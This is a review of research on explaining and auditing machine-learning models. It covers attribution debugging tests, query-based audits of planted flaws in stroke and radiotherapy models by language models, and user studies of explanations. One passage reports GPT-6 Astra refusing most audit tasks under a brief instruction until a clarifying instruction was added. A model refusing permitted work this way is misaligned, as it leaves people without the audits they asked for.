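Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and examined the heat maps that attribution methods produce. For the first bug, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that always showed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

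Fifteen attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, mostly highlighted the background, as they should. The researchers scored each map by its visual similarity to a correct one, with identical images scoring 1 and unrelated images close to 0. When the correct map marked the whole background evenly, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. A more lenient standard weighted the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal, and all 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on it.

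The methods did worse on the other bugs:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. The maps for a mislabelled image looked much like those from a network trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99), so they were little help in finding the errors.
- **Lost weights.** When the researchers replaced a network's upper layers with random numbers, guided backpropagation and several related methods still drew nearly the same maps.
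- **Unfamiliar inputs.** Maps for pictures of clothing often looked similar whether the network had learned to recognise clothing or something else entirely.

In the same study, 54 people played quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 with two of the attribution methods and 3 with integrated gradients. A sound classifier also got a median of 3 with integrated gradients. Participants rejected the other defective classifiers more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

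Later work cast doubt on the one clear success. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same bird and dog pictures and found that it was accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone, so a map that highlighted only the background would have been wrong. To remove this ambiguity, they gave photographs of similar bird species random labels and then altered every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark. A network could reach high accuracy only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and for those nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region, but a random map would have scored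 40% because the altered regions covered that much of the image on average.

An auditor usually doesn't know which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. On images with the tag, they measured how similar each network's explanation maps were to a map of the tag alone. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and from 0.41 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that a network used it. On images without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. In a study with 200 people, participants who had not been told about possible spurious signals failed to reject the defective models, whichever of three kinds of explanation they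 used. Among participants who had been told, only those using a method that tests concepts chosen in advance rejected them.

The researchers determined which networks relied on the tag by adding it to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this what-if query without a heat map. Zhou and colleagues make the same point, and see the purpose of attributions as finding artefacts that nobody has anticipated. Attributions were ineffective at this in the 2022 tests.

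*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the planted-correlation design to check a set of tests for choosing between attribution methods. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions back to regions of particular training images and reported that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attributions miss. Their method requires the training images, so someone with only query access could not use it.

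### An audit of stroke models by queries alone

What-if queries share part of the problem, since an explainer can't try every mark that might appear in a photograph. A table with 25 named inputs is easier to search. Liu and Yang used such a table, from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, to test whether GPT-6 Astra could find planted flaws through queries.

They trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, for a total of 32 models. Each copy had a function δ added to its log-odds:

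- **An underestimated group.** δ was −1.0 for patients who met two or three conditions. If the risk model had this flaw for patients with both a and b, the 75-year-old's risk would fall from 73% to 50%, and the hospital would no longer flag them.
- **A reversed risk factor.** δ was −2(f(x) − f(x<sub>ref</sub>)), where x<sub>ref</sub> is the same patient with the factor at its reference value. If the factor were b, having it would lower the 75-year-old's log-odds by 2.0 instead of raising them by 2.0.
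- **An implausible step.** δ was +1.0 or −1.0 above some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. The risk model's jump at age 70 has this form.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules in a private repository before training any model, and revised seven points of the plan before the first audit. They did not register the plan publicly. Programs did all the judging. The researchers examined the query log and found no attempt to look inside the tool instead of querying the model.

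GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The one it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects, which averaged only 0.29 in log-odds. A script written by Liu and Yang, which also used queries, found all 24 flaws. They had designed it to search for these three kinds of flaw and given it a list of risk factors whose direction of effect is medically established, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply that knowledge and devise its own search.

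GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check set in advance, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described real features below the size threshold or effects present only in some patients. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something that a later analysis could not find in the model. This share was 9% for steps, 33% for groups of patients and 55% for risk factors said to work in the wrong direction. Of the 22 wrong-direction reports that passed the check, at least 21 described planted reversals.

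The order of the reports helped when a model had a serious flaw. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list, and the first item passed the check in only six of those 21. A user who takes the first item seriously would therefore usually be right about a flawed model and usually wrong about a clean one. Liu and Yang propose having a program check every report by querying the model before a person reads it. A user can't check a single heat map this way.

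### Faithful surrogates and what they leave out

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates reproduced the audited models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976 and an average error of 0.126, compared with 0.959 and 0.186 for surrogates fitted by an analyst. The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra because its surrogates had more terms, with a median of 128 against the analyst's 42. A person could not simulate 128 terms mentally, especially as about 25 of them were products of two inputs. The prompt allowed as many terms as necessary, so the study doesn't show how faithful a ten-term surrogate would have been.

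The audits were much better evidence about the models than about stroke. A surrogate that describes a model well may also describe its noise. In the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that were not among the established risk factors, and Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who had joined the trial later. A regression on these new patients confirmed the direction of only 11% with 95% confidence, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. The rate was 28% for an ordinary regression scan of the training data, which proposed a shorter list of its strongest candidates. Among relationships that passed the same check on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan.

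### The missing comparison with attributions

Liu and Yang did not give anyone feature attributions for the same 32 models, so their study cannot show that people find more flaws with queries than with attributions. The risk model gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. The table shows its Baseline Shapley values for the 75-year-old with both conditions after each kind of flaw is planted, again using the 60-year-old as the baseline.

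| Model | Log-odds | a | b | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Lowered by 1.0 for patients with a and b | 0.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Effect of b reversed | −3.0 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.0 |
| Lowered by 1.0 from age 65 | 0.0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0 |

The reversal is easy to see because b now has a negative value. The underestimated group is harder to see, since 1.25 and 0.75 look reasonable to someone who has never seen the original values. The planted step is invisible because, for this patient, the drop at 65 cancels the rise at 70. Age therefore gets a value of 0, although the model now predicts a lower risk for a 67-year-old than for a 60-year-old. A sweep over age would show both steps.

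However, this example covers only one patient. An analyst who plotted the age attributions of many patients would probably see the steps too, but would need many more queries. A fair test would give one group such plots and another group query access, then count the flaws each group finds.

### Flaws of an unannounced kind

Both GPT-6 Astra and the script knew what kinds of fault to look for. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) withheld this information from their auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5. Their small networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans and were supposed to refer a request to a physicist if any of four rules applied, for example if its dose goals contradicted each other. The researchers used the training data to make some networks ignore one rule, shift a safety threshold in others, and teach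 a third set to let certain requests through when the tumour volume fell in a narrow range. Claude received the four rules in words.

In the query condition, Claude Opus 5.5 could submit up to three batches of 50 made-up requests. It found the flaw in all five networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but in only one of three with a hidden trigger. A limited number of queries can easily miss a trigger that fires only in a narrow range. Claude also cleared the one healthy network. Each audit took two to three minutes.

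The written rules made the task easier because they gave the correct decision for every possible request, a standard that a stroke model lacks. Using a coded version of the rules, a program ran all 21 networks on about 400,000 requests and separated the flawed ones from the healthy ones in 0.4 seconds.

### Query access and access to the weights

Nusrat and Nusrat mainly wanted to know whether Claude Opus 5.5 could find the flaws by reading the networks' weights, without running any code. It found the flaw in all 15 networks that had an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and it found one of the three triggers. On the networks audited both ways, it found as many flaws by reading weights as by making queries. Its descriptions based on queries were less exact. Later tests fully confirmed 5 of 11 claims from the query condition, against 32 of the 38 from all other audits. But when reading weights,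 Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks without being told to give a final answer.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested the effects of access to weights and the ability to calculate separately. They trained networks on simulated data from brain haemorrhage patients, with a threshold or an interaction planted in the data. With the weights printed in the prompt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it recovered the interaction in only one of three runs. When it could run code, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs, the code could obtain the network's predictions but not its weights, and the results were as accurate as with the weights.

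An audit for biased labels gave a similar result. In one simulated data set, many deaths among women farmers over 65 had gone unrecorded, so the network underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. A script that tried every combination of up to three conditions, with an optional age limit, found the group in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65.

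The wording of the instructions also mattered. Without tools and with only a one-sentence instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. It argued, for example, that a group's risk can't be "too low" without a reference model. This is a real non-identifiability problem, but an auditor can deal with it by choosing and stating a reference. After Liu and Yang added an instruction to do so, GPT-6 Astra declined none of 24 tasks.

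These networks were small and smooth, and each condition had only three runs. In the later stroke study, surrogates for two clean neural networks had a mean R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them, so the pattern held on real data too. A hospital could therefore get a useful audit of a model whose vendor keeps the weights secret, provided the interface returns probabilities and permits enough queries.

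### Choosing experiments or reading fixed results

A language model that audits by query decides what to ask next. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether this freedom improves explanations, but in a different setting. Their systems had full access to the internals of language models and explained the roles of components inside them. One system, based on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed hypotheses and ran its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component. The other used the same model to produce an explanation in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

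On six tasks that human researchers had already analysed, the two systems matched the published explanations about equally well. Haklay and colleagues doubt that this result is conclusive, because the score gave no credit for testing a hypothesis on new cases, which only the first system could do. Claude Opus 4.1 could also recite the published answer to at least one task without running any experiments, which would help both systems. A second measure, which did not use the published answers, checked whether components that a system had grouped together could be swapped with little effect on the model's output. On average, the system that chose its own experiments did better on two of five tasks and slightly worse on the other three.

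The fixed results covered every available type of experiment, which may have left little for further experiments to add. Choosing queries should matter more when each answer narrows down the next question, as in the search for the step at age 70. Neither the stroke audits nor the radiotherapy audits included a language model given a fixed set of predictions, so they cannot show how much of their success came from the choice of queries.

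## Experiments in which people predict or steer a model

An auditor such as GPT-6 Astra can run many queries and keep every answer. People forget more and calculate more slowly, so an explanation can contain the right information and still not help them. Researchers use simulation and editing tests to find out what people learn from explanations.

### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal ran their tests in 2020 with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some tests used a model that predicts income from tabular data, and others used a neural network that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

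- LIME listed the five most important words or variables with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word that has to be present, under which the model very probably keeps its prediction.
- Decision Boundary listed a series of edits that leads to the opposite prediction.
- Prototype showed the stored example that the new case most resembled. It works only with a network built around such examples, so this group had to predict a different model from the others.
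- Composite combined the other four.

Without explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly for 63% of the texts and 71% of the tabular cases. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test. Bold marks changes that were significant at the 5% level.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
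|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of these estimates, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 5 points. The two bold results are also uncertain, because about one of 20 comparisons would look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Results look more favourable overall in the counterfactual test, where all five methods have a positive average, than in the forward test, where only two do. This may be because the explanations stayed on screen in the counterfactual test, while participants in the forward test had to remember what they had learned.

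One of the failures shows how an explanation of a single prediction can leave a what-if question unanswered. The network classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the prediction negative. Only 7 of 13 answers from participants with explanations were correct. Anchor's rule for the positive prediction required the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. LIME had listed all three changed words, but with weights too small for anyone to expect the prediction to flip.

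Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model more accurately when they rated the explanation highly, so a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for a simulation test. For text, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

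### Editing reviews with the model's answers in view

Hase and Bansal chose the edits themselves, but in 2021 Arora and colleagues let 173 crowd workers edit hotel reviews and see the model's new prediction and confidence within seconds. The models classified reviews as genuine or fake. People do this correctly only about 60% of the time, so participants could not rely much on their own judgment of the reviews. One model was a logistic regression that gives each word a weight (87.8% accurate). The other was BERT, a neural network that also uses each word's context (89.8% accurate).

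The study had seven groups of about 25 people. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, and earned $20 plus 10 cents per correct guess and 20 cents per flipped prediction. All groups could query the model throughout, including the two control groups, which received no explanations. The other five groups also saw highlighted words, but only during training.

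For logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own coefficients. For BERT, they came from LIME, integrated gradients or a linear surrogate called a student. The original data set had only 1,600 reviews, so Arora and colleagues downloaded another 13,700 from TripAdvisor, had BERT classify them, and trained the student to reproduce BERT's answers. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. One group of participants saw words highlighted according to the student's coefficients, and another also got a list of the 20 words with the most weight towards each class.

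The table gives the results, with the average reduction in confidence in percentage points.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Flipped in training | Flipped in test | Confidence reduction in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, linear student | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
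| BERT, linear student and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about either model. LIME did not help people flip BERT's predictions in either phase, and integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible. The student with its word list raised the share of flipped test predictions from 12.4% to 31.6%. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate a gain of 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). The estimated gain from the student's highlights alone was 7.3 points, but the confidence interval (−0.8 to 15.4) includes zero.

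The coefficients of the logistic regression were a perfectly accurate explanation, and people used them well while they could see them. In the test phase, however, these people flipped hardly more predictions than the control group, though they lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level, but the interval they report (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero.

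LIME failed even though participants followed its highlights. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions fell on the top fifth of the highlighted words, more than with any other explanation and compared with about 20% if participants had chosen words at random. But edits to these words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student. Participants with the word list used it in about one in five edits, in both training and testing.

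### Why people could steer a model they could not predict

Arora and colleagues chose the editing task because a person has to weigh all the evidence in a review to predict its class, but may be able to change the predicted class by editing a few words. Suppose someone has learned that two words in a 150-word review each add 0.5 to the log-odds of "fake" in a linear model. If the other words together can add anything from −3 to +3, knowing this does little to help the person predict the class. But if the model returns log-odds of 0.8 (69% fake), deleting both words lowers them to −0.2 (45%) and flips the prediction.

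The editing task also let people try one edit after another and see the effect of each, whereas they had to guess the prediction once and without help. The accuracy figures average the guesses on all 30 reviews, including the first, which participants made before they had seen any explanation. If people improved towards the end, these averages would partly hide it.

Judging by the student's own accuracy, anyone who could have run it in their head would probably have predicted BERT correctly almost nine times out of ten, but the two groups that learned from it scored 60.5% and 55.7%. The student was faithful enough to be useful, but with a coefficient for every word, it was far too big to memorise. A list of 40 words was short enough to memorise, and people could apply it to any review.

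The list also makes it harder to say why the student did better than LIME. LIME's weights applied to one review at a time, so participants had to work out what the 20 training reviews had in common, whereas the student had already generalised from 13,700 reviews. Averaging LIME's weights over many reviews would also produce a list of important words, but no group received a list made this way. The experiment shows that a short global summary helps people steer BERT, but not that the summary has to come from a surrogate.

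### How large a model people can handle

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the size of a model while keeping its predictions the same. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

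$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

One version of the model had six inputs that the other lacked, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of the participants who had a model saw its coefficients. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

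In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for new ones. Those who saw the two-input formula made the smallest errors, while those who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, had the same result. The researchers had predicted the advantage of the small formula but noticed the disadvantage of the large one only afterwards. Since everyone had studied the same ten examples, seeing eight coefficients seems to have made it harder to use those examples.

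Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input version as a black box, although following it would have improved their estimates. They were also worse at noticing a serious mistake. For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the model predicted $1,516,000. With one bathroom, it would have predicted $816,000. Participants who saw the coefficients could have worked this out, because each bathroom added $350,000, yet they corrected the price less than those with a black box.

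Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment, and their later experiments support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw its coefficients no longer did worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, they did worse again, except when a message told participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who are shown a formula may therefore not ask the what-if question that would reveal its flaw.

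In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people complete models to run by hand. The data had two to five features and were artificial, so that nobody could use background knowledge. Each participant worked with a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, and with a logistic regression and a small neural network laid out as worksheets of multiplications and additions. After calculating the output for one input, they had to give the output for a slightly changed one. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The table shows the results for the 930 of 1,000 participants who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

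| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

For the neural network, participants' answers to the what-if question were not measurably better than guessing, even though they could see every weight and some had spent more than half an hour on the first calculation. A single query would have given them the answer, which is a good reason to offer query access even when a model's workings are public.

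Weld and Bansal hold that predicting the effect of a change is easier than simulating the model. Participants answered the what-if questions much faster than they simulated the model, but no more accurately. This does not refute Weld and Bansal, because participants had to name the new class, without space to recalculate, and not just predict the effect of the change. But it suggests that people's quick answers to such questions are unreliable for anything more complicated than a small tree.

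Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on an input. In their example trees, a path with five splits took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. For trees, accuracy fell as the count rose. The other two types showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts varied less. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of about 100 operations, although the network format may have been the problem. A surrogate with 128 terms, the median in Liu and Yang's stroke audits, could exceed this limit through its additions alone.

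### How people misread attributions

Attributions are shorter than a complete model, but people still have to know how to use them. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge the health of imaginary aliens, or the conduct of the aliens' doctors, and to write down their strategies. To help, participants saw an attribution score for each measurement, which the researchers constructed themselves instead of using LIME or SHAP. Some sets of scores were as faithful as possible to the model near the case. Others were sparse (mostly zeros), robust (the same for similar cases), or both.

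Only 156 of the 287 recruits passed a comprehension check on the basic information, including which measurement had the biggest effect. They saw ten examples with correct answers and then answered 30 questions with the attributions still on screen. The instructions explained how to read the numbers but not how to use them for the task.

In one task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement. The correct method was to check whether its attribution was zero, but four people checked whether it was the smallest. In the risk model, this rule would lead them to conclude that age was not used, because its Shapley value of 1.0 is the lowest of the three, even though the model does use it. In another task, one participant thought that the measurements should match the attributions. Three people multiplied each measurement by its attribution and added up the results,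 which would have been right for predicting an output but not for their task. Another 15 said they had no strategy. In 16 cases, people ignored the attributions and tried to infer rules from the ten examples, usually without success.

The most useful kind of attribution depended on the task. Faithful attributions were clearly best for detecting a forbidden input, while robust ones worked better than sparse ones for what-if questions. The model in the what-if task had a steady overall trend with small ripples, and robust attributions described the trend. Suppose an alien's risk rises with its pulse overall but dips slightly around the present value. An attribution faithful near this value is negative, so it suggests that a faster pulse lowers the risk, which is wrong for any large increase.

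However, the strategies participants wrote down cast doubt on this explanation. Many successful participants with robust attributions had not used them and had learned the trend from the examples instead. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that the numbers were easy to ignore because they never changed. If so, the examples helped people answer the what-if questions, and the attributions just didn't distract them.

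The groups were small, with a median of ten people. A computer simulation had predicted 17 differences between kinds of attribution, but only 7 appeared when all participants were included. Thirteen appeared in the top-scoring half of each group, but that result is hard to interpret because the researchers selected people by the same score they were comparing. They also tested whether sparse attributions help people who are short of time, which might explain why small models did well in some earlier studies. With a time limit, no difference between kinds of attribution was significant across all participants.

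*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people again split into those who found a strategy and those who didn't. The 200 participants saw line graphs of artificial signals and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI had chosen. Highlighting was meant to mark the part of the graph that decided the class. For one group it was always in the right place, and for the others it overlapped with that part by 85%, 70% or 55%.

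Participants' predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct, but accuracy did not fall further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Less correct highlighting reduced the number of participants who succeeded, instead of making everyone slightly worse. A small improvement in the accuracy of an attribution may therefore make no difference to its users. Some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, so a correct prediction doesn't always show that someone has understood the rule. Baer and colleagues found that participants' own ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. In practice, users usually cannot tell whether highlighting is fully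 correct.

### Crowd workers, short training and older models

Because these experiments assigned people to explanations at random, they are good evidence of how different presentations affect beginners. Apart from the students in Hase and Bansal's tests, most participants were crowd workers who had never seen the model and spent less than two hours with it. They studied at most 20 examples, and none in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. A doctor who uses the same risk score every day for months sees far more of its predictions. That doctor might learn to anticipate the score without any explanation, or might have enough time to learn how to use an explanation.

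Doctors also have expectations about the inputs. The experiments with aliens and artificial signals deliberately excluded such prior knowledge, which makes it easier to tell whether an explanation taught people anything. But prior knowledge could help a doctor notice an absurd prediction, or lead the doctor to assume that the model reasons like a colleague. People could use some everyday knowledge in the apartment experiments, and they still overlooked an implausible price when there were too many numbers on the screen.

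The age of the models matters more for text than for tables. BERT and the film review network are much smaller than today's language models, and the words that affect their predictions may not affect those of newer models. Current models can also explain their own answers in sentences, which word highlights cannot do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests these explanations with Hase and Bansal's method of comparing users' guesses before and after an explanation, with both people and language models as the users. For tabular data, linear models and small trees are still used and studied, and people's ability to do mental arithmetic has not improved since 2018. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rules with the weights of a logistic regression, and asks participants to change an attribute themselves to get a different prediction, as Doshi-Velez and Kim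 originally proposed.

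## Experiments comparing interactive and static explanations

An experiment can show what interaction adds only by comparing participants who have it with participants who don't. Arora and colleagues let everyone query the model, including their control groups, and most other experiments gave everyone a fixed explanation. A few studies vary whether the explanation is interactive. Their results depend on what the researchers measured and on whether the interactive group also got more information.

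### Changing inputs or browsing fixed cases

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 crowd workers to learn how an algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The researchers had trained the algorithm, a linear model with 15 inputs, on 100 invented applicants.

The experiment compared four interfaces, each either interactive or static and either white-box or black-box. Participants using an interactive version could change any of an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while those using a static version could only browse a fixed set of applicants. The white-box versions also had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the black-box versions showed only the decision. A control group received only a list of the attributes.

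The main outcome was how well participants could predict the model's behavior, measured with a 12-question quiz. In five questions, participants predicted how the algorithm would classify an applicant or which of three applicants it would rate highest. In four, they chose which of several changes would help an applicant most. In the last three, they predicted the effect of increasing an attribute whose name was hidden, so that they could not rely on their existing beliefs about grades or test scores. The table gives the group averages implied by the published regression coefficients. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 7.

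| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes | Own understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Static, decision only | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Static, with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, decision only | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes. These figures are slightly too high, because they match the regression coefficients only if the comparison group combines the static black-box group with the control group. Comparing interactive and static versions of the same interface gives a gain of 1.8 correct answers without the bar chart and 1.5 with it, for just over four extra minutes. Both gains are more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.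 Cheng and colleagues also claim that all four interfaces beat the plain list, but the regression does not show a significant gain for the static version without bars.

The two middle rows of the interface comparison, static with bars and interactive without them, are the closest thing in this literature to a direct comparison of attributions and what-if queries. The bar chart is in effect a feature attribution, which is exact because the model is linear. People who could query the model but saw no bars got about one more answer right than people who saw the bars but could not query. That difference is only about twice its standard error, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it separately. The people who could query also worked two and a half minutes longer.

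The static black-box interface showed 20 applicants, five from each category, whereas interactive participants could create as many as they liked. They could also create more useful ones, by changing a single attribute at a time. Two real applicants usually differ in many attributes at once, just as the first and third patients in the table of four differ in a, b and age. Comparing those two patients shows that the log-odds fall from 1.0 to −2.0, but not which difference is responsible. A single query that removes b from the first patient isolates the effect of b. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of choosing one's own queries from the benefit of seeing cases that differ in only one input.

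The quiz may also have favoured the interactive group. Cheng and colleagues describe their time measure as time spent using the interfaces to answer the questions, so the tool may have stayed open during the quiz. If it did, interactive participants could have entered some of the quiz cases and copied the answers. They can't have done this every time, or they would have scored close to 12, but even one or two copied answers per person would account for the whole gain.

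Trust did not change in any group. Some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, or that it could not recognise an exceptional applicant. Seeing more clearly how the formula weighs test scores would not resolve either concern. Participants with a bachelor's degree did better on the quiz, but there was no sign that interactivity helped them more or less than it helped others.

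### Decisions made with the model's help

Many people who use a model want to make better decisions, and understanding the model is only a means to that. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured how accurate people's decisions were with help from an AI model. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using two data sets, or identified people's professions from short biographies. The interactive interface let them change the input and see how the model's prediction changed. The static interface showed explanations such as highlighted features.

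Interactive explanations did not reliably improve people's decisions, although participants rated the model's assistance as more useful with them in both reoffending tasks. Participants with interactive explanations could obtain extra predictions, which might have explained an improvement but cannot explain the lack of one.

Knowing more about a model might not help people improve on its predictions, because they have to know when it is wrong, and queries provide information only about the model, not about the people it assesses. Liu and colleagues included cases unlike the model's training data because they expected people to have a better chance of catching its errors there. People working with the model came closer to its accuracy on these cases, and occasionally beat it slightly at predicting reoffending, but interactive explanations did not improve their performance further.

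An exploratory part of the same study suggests that interaction can harm both understanding and decisions. When Liu and colleagues asked participants which features they found important for predicting reoffending, those with interactive explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most in the model's computation. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

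The researchers suspect that interaction reinforced existing biases. This is plausible because people who choose their own queries may start with the inputs they already suspect and stop when they see an effect. Someone who tests only age in the risk model will find a real jump of 1.0 in the log-odds, and may never learn that removing b would have lowered the 75-year-old's log-odds by twice as much. Cheng and colleagues reduced the influence of such expectations by hiding some attribute names, but users of a real system do not have this protection.

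### Keeping the information equal

Researchers can separate the effect of interaction from that of information by giving every group the same content in a different form. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using an algorithm that Austria's public employment service had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. People with high chances would receive less support, and the service would refer people with low chances to another facility. The service tried the algorithm briefly in 2018 but never used it regularly, and legal objections later stopped the project.

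All 30 participants received an explanation based on a flow chart. It followed Hannah, a fictional job-seeker whom the algorithm placed in the medium group, and showed the employee who confirmed the result. Some participants read comments on the chart, some heard the same information in a conversation, and others used an interactive version. They then completed two tasks, including explaining the algorithm in their own words, and discussed its use in society.

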